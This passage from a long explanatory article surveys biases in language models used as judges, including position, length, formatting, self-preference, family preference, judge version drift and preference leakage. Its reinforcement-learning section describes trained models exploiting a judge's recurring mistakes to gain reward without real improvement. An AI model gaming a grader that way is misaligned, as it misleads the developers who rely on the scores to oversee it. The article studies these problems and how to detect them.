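| Count each as a tie, worth half a win | 55% |
| Toss a coin for each | 55% on average, usually between 50% and 60% |
| Leave them out | 57% |

The same judge, with the same preferences, can thus make the new model look much better or clearly worse than the old one. Zheng and colleagues recommended either counting contradictions as ties or randomizing the order of the answers. Random order needs only one call per question and gives the right average over a large benchmark, but it leaves each verdict unreliable. This is a problem when a developer uses verdicts individually, for instance to choose training examples. Counting contradictions as ties is safer, provided the developer also reports how many there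 were. A 55% win rate with 30 contradictions is weaker evidence about individual answers than the same rate with none.

Swapping the order of two answers exposes contradictory verdicts but doesn't settle which answer is better. Zarei and colleagues therefore gave the judges an "Equal" option and had them analyse each summary before comparing the two on four separate criteria. Together, these changes reduced contradictions by 44–65% compared with judging the same criteria without them. The verdict still changed with the order in 11–36% of comparisons, and the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9–29%. In most of the rest, they answered "Equal" both times.

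When judges chose the better summary overall, adding only an "Equal" option increased contradictions in six of eight settings, often because a judge chose "Equal" with the summaries in one order and a winner with the order reversed. The full procedure also did worse than the simple forced choice in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini's contradictions rose from 28% to 36%.

For models such as Jev that return probabilities, a cleaner solution is to average the probabilities from both orders. This always removes position bias, but each comparison has to be run twice. All eight models of this kind that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias. Averaging changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, so some became better judges and others stayed about as good as before.

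### Length, formatting and tone

Early AI judges often rated answers higher for being longer. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer higher 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time.

By 2026, some models had come to penalize padding instead of preferring it. All five current judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues did so, despite instructions to ignore length. The original test by Ye and colleagues could not show this clearly because it padded only the worse answer, so a judge that disliked padding would appear to judge well. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer, which made the judges more likely to reject it.

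*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that models of the previous generation differed in whether they preferred longer answers when the extra text added nothing. The study used pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) favoured the shorter one. When the shorter answer had been cut off before the end, every model chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so the judges could recognise missing content.

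A developer can remove much of the length effect by making the answers equally long. In the *Guardian* experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. Zarei and colleagues then used a program to count the words and return each summary for revision until it was close to a fixed length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. The seven points above 50% may reflect a preference for length or a reward for an extra fact. Fixing the length also means that a model gets no credit for choosing a sensible length itself.

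Formatting had a larger effect than position or length for most of Soumik's judges. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with markdown (the headings, bullet points and bold text common in chatbot replies). On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The simplest remedy is to strip the formatting from both answers before judging. This removes the effect of markdown but not other differences in style, and it is unsuitable when layout is part of the task.

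Tone and citations still influence current judges about as much as they did in 2024. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and found that judges often stopped preferring the better answer once it was emotional. Invented citations also made judges less likely to prefer an answer. Neither result clearly shows bias, because the rewriting may have made the answers harder to understand, and distrusting a fake source is reasonable.

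Better prompts reduce these problems but don't eliminate them. Soumik combined order swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The best configuration still agreed with people in only 71% of cases.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A judge can prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking fits all three verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for such cycles among groups of three models on the benchmark AlpacaEval. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 produced cycles often, and six different prompts did little to reduce them.

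Zarei and colleagues found far fewer cycles after discarding every comparison in which swapping the order changed the winner. At most 1.7% of the remaining groups of three summaries formed a cycle. This filter appears to remove most cycles, but fewer than half of the 800 groups had three stable verdicts and could be kept. In the worst setting only 117 groups remained, and finding no cycles among 117 groups is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

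Another remedy is to collect many comparisons and find the ranking that best fits them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes several such methods. They produce a ranking even when the comparisons contradict each other, so a developer who wants to measure the judge's consistency has to count the cycles separately.

### The opponent and the win rate

Comparing every pair of models is expensive, so many benchmarks compare each model with a single baseline instead. Suppose the judge's preferences form the cycle above and C is the baseline. B then ranks above A because B beats C and A loses to C, even though the judge prefers A when it compares A and B directly.

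The strength of the baseline causes a more common problem. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. They compared each resulting ranking with the ranking from all possible pairs, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the mid-level Gemma 3 27B gave a tau of 0.96. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst baseline, at 0.82. Against human rankings, the best baseline reached 0.58 and o3 reached 0.32.

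As the baseline, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to the baseline on a prompt, the result gives little information about which of them is better. A very weak baseline has the same drawback, because every model beats it.

The waste also affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose the better of two models wins 50% plus d of the prompts on which their results against the baseline differ. To detect this with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the benchmark needs about

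n = ((1.645 + 0.84) / (2d))²

such prompts. For an edge of five points, d is 0.05 and n is about 617. With o3 as the baseline, two models' results differed on only 45% of prompts, so the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as it has. Even the most informative baseline, o3 Mini, would require about 1,010.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer, and otherwise using a mid-ranked model as the baseline. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst candidates. A good baseline doesn't correct the judge's own errors, though. Even when DeepSeek-V3 compared all pairs, its ranking correlated with the human one at a tau of only 0.50. A mid-ranked baseline also falls in rank as models improve, so a benchmark must eventually either replace it, which makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, or keep a baseline that every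 model beats.

Developers often use the previous version of their own model as the baseline. If each of three successive versions wins 60% of comparisons with the one before, we can't infer how often the last version would beat the first. Meta's claim that its models make fewer mistakes than people also relies on a baseline that can change, because the models would compare better if the human reviewers got worse. In tests by Ye and colleagues, showing a judge the earlier draft of an answer had a small effect, changing average scores for the revised answer by between −5.5% and +2.2%, depending on the judge.

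### Single scores and rubric marks

Scoring each answer separately avoids the effects of answer order and of which answers are paired, but makes the result depend on how strict the judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than the human graders and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer. Yet the two models' scores correlated almost equally well with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53, because a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. Strictness therefore matters to a school with a pass mark, though it may not matter to a developer who only ranks essays.

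Adjusting the model's scores to match human grades on some of the essays removes most of the average difference between the two. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Amazon's Nova Lite. After an adjustment based on 100 essays, that fell to 10%, but the model now passed another 16% that had failing human scores.

Scores can also bunch together. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 machine learning proposals the same score. The model had evidently read them, because its written comments were specific to each proposal. When it listed defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, but the spread remained at least 42% below that of the previous version.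 Adjusting the scores afterward cannot separate proposals that received the same score, so the practical remedy is to use another judge or another format.

A milder form, in which judges compress scores toward the middle, is harder to prove. Sunkavalli's judges were generous to the weakest Brazilian essays and very harsh on the strongest, but some of that is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that people overrated. A check on four sets of English essays, each with two human raters, confirmed the compression in two sets but found none in the third and the reverse in the fourth.

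Position also affects rubric marks. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) listed the five possible scores for each criterion in different orders, so that every score appeared equally often in every place. A judge that ignored the order would choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost neutral. The effect remained when there were only two options, so it can affect yes-or-no marks too.

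When the highest-scoring of several answers won, changing the order of the options changed the winner on 15–41% of prompts. Averaging the scores over a few random orders helps, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. But agreement with people rose mainly for strongly biased judges, so a neutral judge gains little from the extra calls.

A good general impression can also raise every mark on a rubric, which is called the halo effect. Sunkavalli roughly halved this effect in the cheaper models by asking for each mark in a separate call. A judge also has less room to favour its own output when marking against a rubric than when choosing between two outputs.

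### When the judge model changes

A new version of the judge can make a system appear to improve or decline when the system hasn't changed. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and average strictness differed within every pair. The move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points. A school that switched between terms would have seen scores fall by about three-quarters of the usual spread among students, even if the students wrote as well as before. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored the essays 125 points higher than Nova Lite.

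Adjusting both versions to the same 100 human-graded essays removed the false decline on average, and the remaining error was at most about 13 points in most cases. Having both versions score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

When a newer version of a model replaces an older one as reviewer, the change in ranking may be a bigger problem than the change in average score. Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three model families on the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some changes would occur even if one version scored everything twice, but adjusting the average does not restore the old ranking. The newer Mistral version gave nearly every proposal the same score,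 unlike the older one, and 59% of the top group changed.

They recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls before using it. If all scores have shifted by a similar amount, the developer can adjust them. If the ranking has changed, the developer needs to rescore the old items. If most items now get the same score, the developer should not adopt the judge. The trial items should resemble the real ones, because Gemma 4 was clearly stricter than Gemma 3 on specially chosen proposals but only slightly stricter, if at all, on ordinary ones.

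Newer judges are not always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases. If a platform screens posts with a fixed threshold, a stricter version of the judge will remove more posts even though the policy hasn't changed.

Artificial Analysis has changed both the judge and the reference point of GDPval-AA, its benchmark on which models produce documents and spreadsheets. In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and GPT-5.2 led with a rating of 1428, according to deeplearning.ai's *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. On June 15, 2026, the company introduced a rotating panel of three judges and set the level of human experts at about 1000, as systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports. Version 2.1 instead fixes DeepSeek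 V4.1 Flash at 1600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

These are Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Moving the reference point adds the same number to every rating, and readers can subtract it. They can't correct for a change of judges this way, because new judges may widen some gaps and reverse others. A rating of 1428 from the first version and one of 1500 from version 2.1 therefore do not show progress. Continuing the series would require the new judges to compare the old outputs again.

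That requires keeping the old outputs, because the old judge may no longer be available. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 graded the Portuguese essays, but the provider withdrew access before the model could grade the English ones.

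## Reviewers that are related to the system they review

Two judges can give different scores even if neither is related to the system under review, but a related judge may also be biased in that system's favour. A developer may grade its chatbot with another model from the same company, or with the same model that wrote the answers. A chatbot can also be related to its judge through training, if it learned from text the judge wrote or from scores the judge gave.

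### A ratio for self-preference

A judge that gives its own answers high marks may be lenient with everyone, or its answers may be good. Self-preference is narrower than that. The judge has to overrate its own output, and by more than it overrates the output of unrelated models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turn this definition into a ratio. They take the requirements that an answer really fails and count how many of them the judge marks as met. The ratio is

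(share of its own failed requirements that the judge passes) / (average share for unrelated models).

Here is an invented example with four models.

| Who wrote the answers | Requirements failed | Failures the judge passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| A model from the judge's family | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Unrelated model A | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Unrelated model B | 50 | 11 | 22% |

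The unrelated models average 20%, so the self-preference ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, and the family-preference ratio is 25/20, or 1.25. A judge that passes 60% of every model's failures is a poor grader, but both its ratios are 1 because it treats all models the same.

A high ratio doesn't mean errors are common. A judge that passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' has a ratio of 20, and so does a judge that passes 100% and 5%.

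### Requirements that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues used two sets of tasks with automatic checks, so that they knew which requirements each answer failed. IFEval gives instructions about format and length. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems, and each of 5,685 hidden tests counted as one requirement. Twelve models did the tasks and then graded all the answers.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but most were close to it, and only two were clearly above what chance could produce. The differences were much larger on LiveCodeBench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, GPT-oss-120B 6.0 and GPT-5 20. Qwen 3 235B had a ratio of 0.83, so it was if anything harder on its own programs.

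GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to misjudge its own failed programs than other models'. So neither an objective criterion nor a capable judge eliminates self-preference. On IFEval, self-preference was clearly stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they worked through a rubric.

Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Many of its 48,562 requirements concern tone or clinical judgement, which no program can check, so they used a majority vote of five large models as the reference standard. They compared the score each model got from a judge with the score it got from the vote, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6.

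The 11 points come from a very small model whose verdicts matched the vote on only 71% of requirements. It also added 8 points to Gemma 3 12B and 6 to Gemma 3 27B. Few developers would use it to rank frontier models, so GPT-5's bonus is the more relevant figure. GPT-5 may have deserved part of that bonus, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored it 1.9 points above the vote, and the vote may have underrated it. Not every judge favoured itself. Both Llama judges passed fewer of their own failures than of other models' failures, with ratios of 0.7 and 0.8.

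Judges also favoured themselves more on requirements that describe a fault, such as giving an unsafe dose, than on those that describe a merit. The bias was larger for requirements about communication and emergency referrals than for those about following instructions.

### Better answers and harder questions

The most obvious objection to a claim of self-preference is that the judge's own answer may be better. Counting only failed requirements addresses this objection, but the judge may still have graded its own answer wrongly because the question was too hard for it. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges graded far worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and these include every question a judge got wrong.

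Pombal and colleagues tried to rule this out by sorting the programs by how often the twelve judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group that contained its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 among the hardest programs but was higher among easier ones. This control is only partial, because GPT-5 can still misread a problem that is easy for the twelve judges on average.

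Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a more direct test. They start with a question that the judge answered wrongly and a rival answered correctly, and measure the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer. Then they replace that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the rival's answer, and measure again. Self-preference is the difference,

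P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer).

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. The 19-point difference is a better measure of its self-preference than the 62% alone. Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 19% of the time and for other models' 31% of the time, so it showed no self-preference.

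The researchers repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 51% of the earlier examples, each one judge on one dataset, remained statistically significant. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the older method also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had seemed to favour their own news summaries, but they voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for their own.

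Self-preference remained in all six tests on translation and truthfulness, and for seven of eleven judges on MMLU. It was often larger in the bigger Qwen models. It nearly disappeared on a set of maths problems, where only two of eleven judges still showed significant self-preference. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it in some cases and increased it in others.

The baseline's substitute answer may be wrong in a different way from the judge's, and so easier to reject. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and the results were similar but less precise. The models are old, and some of the maths results rest on 20 to 30 wrong answers per judge. On open-ended tasks, other models decided which answer was inferior.

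The baseline changes the explanation more than it changes the advice to developers. Suppose a judge model and a rival each get 80 of 100 questions right and miss different questions. The judge passes every correct answer, half of the wrong answers to questions it can't solve, and a tenth of the wrong answers to questions it can solve, regardless of which model wrote them.

| | Truly correct | Wrong answers passed | Score |
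|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 80 | 10 of 20 | 90 |
| The rival's answers | 80 | 2 of 20 | 82 |

This judge shows no self-preference on Roytburg and colleagues' test, because it treats all wrong answers to the same question alike. But its ratio, as Pombal and colleagues define it, is 5, and it puts itself eight points ahead of an equally good rival. A developer who wants a fair comparison has to avoid this judge, even though it isn't partial to its own work.

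### Choosing between equally good answers

When a model prefers its own answer to an equally good one, quality can't explain the preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, built pairs of equally good answers from 20 models' responses to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

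Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge made it both times. Because some judges rarely make a stable choice, the researchers compared each result with a baseline, which was how often the same judge chose a given answer in pairs written entirely by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, 31 points above its baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline of 42%.

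Eight of the 20 judges favoured themselves, nine favoured the other models, and three showed almost no preference. Self-preference is therefore not a general property of language models, and deducting a fixed amount from the score each judge gives itself would make some scores worse. Capable judges weren't reliably fairer than weak ones.

These results depend on the paired answers being equal in quality. The two scoring models agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Three experts who grouped answers of similar quality agreed with the automatic labels on 80% of deliberately difficult pairs. If the two scoring models overrate Claude's answers, some of Claude's apparent underrating of its own answers is accurate grading. The paper's breakdown by task type isn't usable, because two of its tables give different bias values, 0.86 and 0.34, for the same Qwen model on the same text generation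 tasks.

Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among strongly biased judges. Using only a new prompt, they had each judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict.

### When ranks and scores disagree

Another way to hold quality constant is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical search service. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. The same eight models then scored all the answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them from best to worst, without seeing which model had written each one.

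The main measure of bias is the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer, minus the rank given by the judge that wrote it. If the others put an answer fifth on average and its author puts it second, the bias is three places. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places.

| Judge | Places gained in rank | Points gained in score (0–5) | Rivals it ranked below itself |
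|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower. These could both be true if Terra scores every model strictly. Suppose the other judges give Terra's answer 4.4 and its rivals' answers 4.0, while Terra gives itself 3.65 and its rivals 2.9. Terra has lowered its own score by 0.75 but its rivals' scores by 1.1, which widens its lead. Raw scores alone would wrongly suggest that Terra underrates itself. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem on HealthBench by first subtracting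 each judge's average strictness.

The share of rivals a judge ranks below itself is the least useful of the three measures because it mixes bias with quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly all its rivals, but the outside judges also ranked its answers about second on average. That high ranking also makes its bias of 0.97 places hard to compare with Sol's 2.94. An answer that others rank second can rise by only one place, so Opus's bias was close to the largest possible.

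The bias was about the same when the judges ranked answers without criteria (1.26 places), and about half as large in simulated consultations with patients (0.53 to 0.62 places). There are no physician ratings yet, so Ansari and colleagues can't show which judge was right about any answer. Sol may value something in its own answers that doctors would value too. A hospital choosing between these models would still get a different winner depending on the judge. The two OpenAI judges had the largest bias in this study. OpenAI's models are also the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

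### Preference for relatives

A developer might try to avoid self-preference by grading with a different model from its own line. Ansari and colleagues pooled each family's two models and found a family effect of 1.27 places, but that figure includes judges grading their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated family preference from self-preference by ensuring that no judge saw its own output. The study used 194 prompts and four older families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts.

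Awuni and colleagues test for family preference by checking whether Qwen's answers, for example, get more support from the Qwen judge than from the other judges. They show that the usual test, which checks whether a judge supports its own family more than the others, mostly measures quality. A Qwen judge may be right to favour Qwen, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four. In the table, support is the average share of comparisons a family wins, with a contradictory pair of verdicts counted as half a win.

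| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Corrected preference | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

When answer quality is held constant, Qwen and Yi both favor their own answers by 7.6 points. The usual measure makes Qwen look badly biased but misses Yi's bias, because Yi's answers were the weakest and Yi didn't put them first even though it overrated them.

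The average preference was 6.7 points, larger than most gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten (median 1.1 points), although the two quantities aren't strictly comparable. The average may also understate the preference, because the judges gave contradictory verdicts on 55% of pairs when the order changed, and every contradiction counted as a tie. Controlling for human verdicts on some of the pairs left the effect unchanged, but the two annotators agreed only moderately.

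The judges may prefer their own family's answers partly because the text is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it reads, and on average these judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The judges may favour text they find predictable, or a family's shared training may make its text both predictable to its judge and better by that judge's standards. Separating these explanations would require changing how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

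### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

In the medical study, hiding the author's name did little to stop judges from favouring their own text. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with its model's name, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so judges evidently don't need the name to show this bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections of ideas instead of written text. Ten models each chose 20 items from a shared list of 200 one-sentence ideas for a story, and repeated this 30 times. The models wrote no stories, so the selections contained no trace of their writing style, but a simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection half of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

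Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above other models' and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 above, while two judges scored their own well below. But most judges scored Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

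They then told the judges that a selection was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The judges scored the same selections 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the judge's own. The true source of the selection had no measurable effect. Six of the ten judges both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of work labelled as someone else's.

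The effect was smaller on research proposals. Those labelled as the judge's own scored 0.2 points higher for overall quality on a ten-point scale, but slightly lower for feasibility.

These results seem to conflict with the medical study, where judges favoured their own answers without labels and adding names made little difference. The most likely reason is that the medical answers were ordinary text with a recognisable style. The labels also differ, since a model that reads "gpt-5.6-sol" above an answer may not connect the name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Developers who have a model review its own draft often use wording like "your own" in the prompt. They can easily remove the label's effect by presenting the draft as unsigned text, though this doesn't remove any preference for familiar text.

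### When the judge wrote the training data

A judge can be related to a system from outside its own model family. Many developers train small models on answers written by a larger one, because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. If the larger model or a relative of it later judges the smaller model, the answers it reviews share its own habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name.

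GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B acted as teachers. Each answered 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of two small models, the students, were trained on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged contests between the students. The leakage score for two teachers is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both, averaged over the two teachers' students. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests against Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. If Gemini's student gains as much when Gemini judges, the leakage score is 20%.

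The score was 23.6% for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and 27.9% for Qwen students. A score of 23.6% means that when two students are equally good, each wins about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other's. The score was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama. But it can rise only if the two teachers disagree, so it would not reflect a preference that GPT-4o and Llama share.

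Leakage became weaker as the relationship between the judge and the author of the training data became more distant.

| Author of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same developer | 2.8% |

It also grew steadily with the share of such data in the training set, and there was no safe amount below which it vanished.

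Judges recognised their students' answers with accuracy near or below chance, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer won't reveal the problem. A small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82% of the time. Much of the leakage comes from style and formatting. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

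Li and colleagues also tested remedies on answers that people had labelled. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its students' answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it made the opposite mistake. Warning it in the prompt didn't reduce this gap (18.3 points), and step-by-step reasoning reduced it slightly (15.6). Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The only evidence from a public leaderboard is thin: three versions of Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked on average 1.3 places higher when GPT-4 judged than when people voted.

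### When the system learns from the judge's verdicts

Li and colleagues also trained students on the judges' choices between pairs of answers, without showing them any text the judges had written, and the leakage score was only 5.2%. But this was one round of training on a fixed set of verdicts. In reinforcement learning, the system repeatedly writes new answers, gets scores from the judge and adjusts, so it has many chances to find whatever the judge overrates.

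*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with medical and scientific questions. One model scored answers against a rubric during training, and three frontier models from different families graded the results. With a weak training judge, the reward rose a lot, but much of the gain did not show up in the outside grades, and the gap widened as training went on. The trained models had learned to exploit a few of the judge's recurring mistakes. For example, the judge gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, so an answer that names only a drug can earn the point even if the rubric also requires the dose.

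A stronger training judge reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained system, but judges without the rubric preferred the original, because the rubric omitted important flaws that an answer can have. An outside judge that uses the same rubric can't detect these omissions, even though it is independent of the training judge.

Developers can check for this problem during training. In the procedure described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same new answers every 20 steps. Suppose the training judge gives 50 points at the start and the outside judge gives 45. If that five-point gap stays constant, it is harmless, because it only means that one judge is more lenient. If the scores later reach 80 and 52, the gap has grown to 28 points, and most of the apparent improvement shows up only in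 the training judge's scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a training judge to study how they lead to such exploitation.

The choice of training judge also affects the resulting system. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen model with the same rubrics under five different judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. No judge grades that test, so the difference can't come from a grader sharing the training judge's preferences.

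Training with some judges mainly made the model write longer answers. Before training, 4% of its answers reached a 4,000-character limit. After training with GPT-oss-120B as the judge, 97% did, and with GPT-4o-mini, 43% did. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini training reduced that to 0.2%, while the score rose slightly.

GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, but the system trained with it scored 0.296 in the test with the length limit, behind the systems trained with Gemini (0.310) and DeepSeek (0.317). Using the same judge for training and grading therefore doesn't guarantee the best score, but it still makes the score poor evidence of improvement.

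### Grading a model made by the same developer

When a developer grades its own new model, the judge can be related to it in several of these ways at once. It may belong to the same family, have written some of the training data and have supplied rewards. The HealthBench results of Pombal and colleagues suggest how much the choice of judge could matter. The table shows how much each judge changed GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the lead given by the vote of five models.

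| Judge | Change in GPT-5's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +2.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | −0.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.8 |

Of these judges, GPT-5 gives itself the most favourable result, as one would expect. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't favour itself over GPT-5, and GPT-oss-120B, which OpenAI also made, reduced GPT-5's lead. The largest shift came from Gemma, which has no connection to OpenAI or Anthropic. An unrelated judge can still be inaccurate, so a developer who switches to one should also check its accuracy.

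Publishing each judge's score separately would let readers see differences between judges that an average hides. Using judges from several model families can also help, although in tests by Pombal and colleagues, a vote among five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it. For important claims, an answer key, a program that runs the code or a sample of human grades provides evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

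## Panels and second opinions that share the same errors

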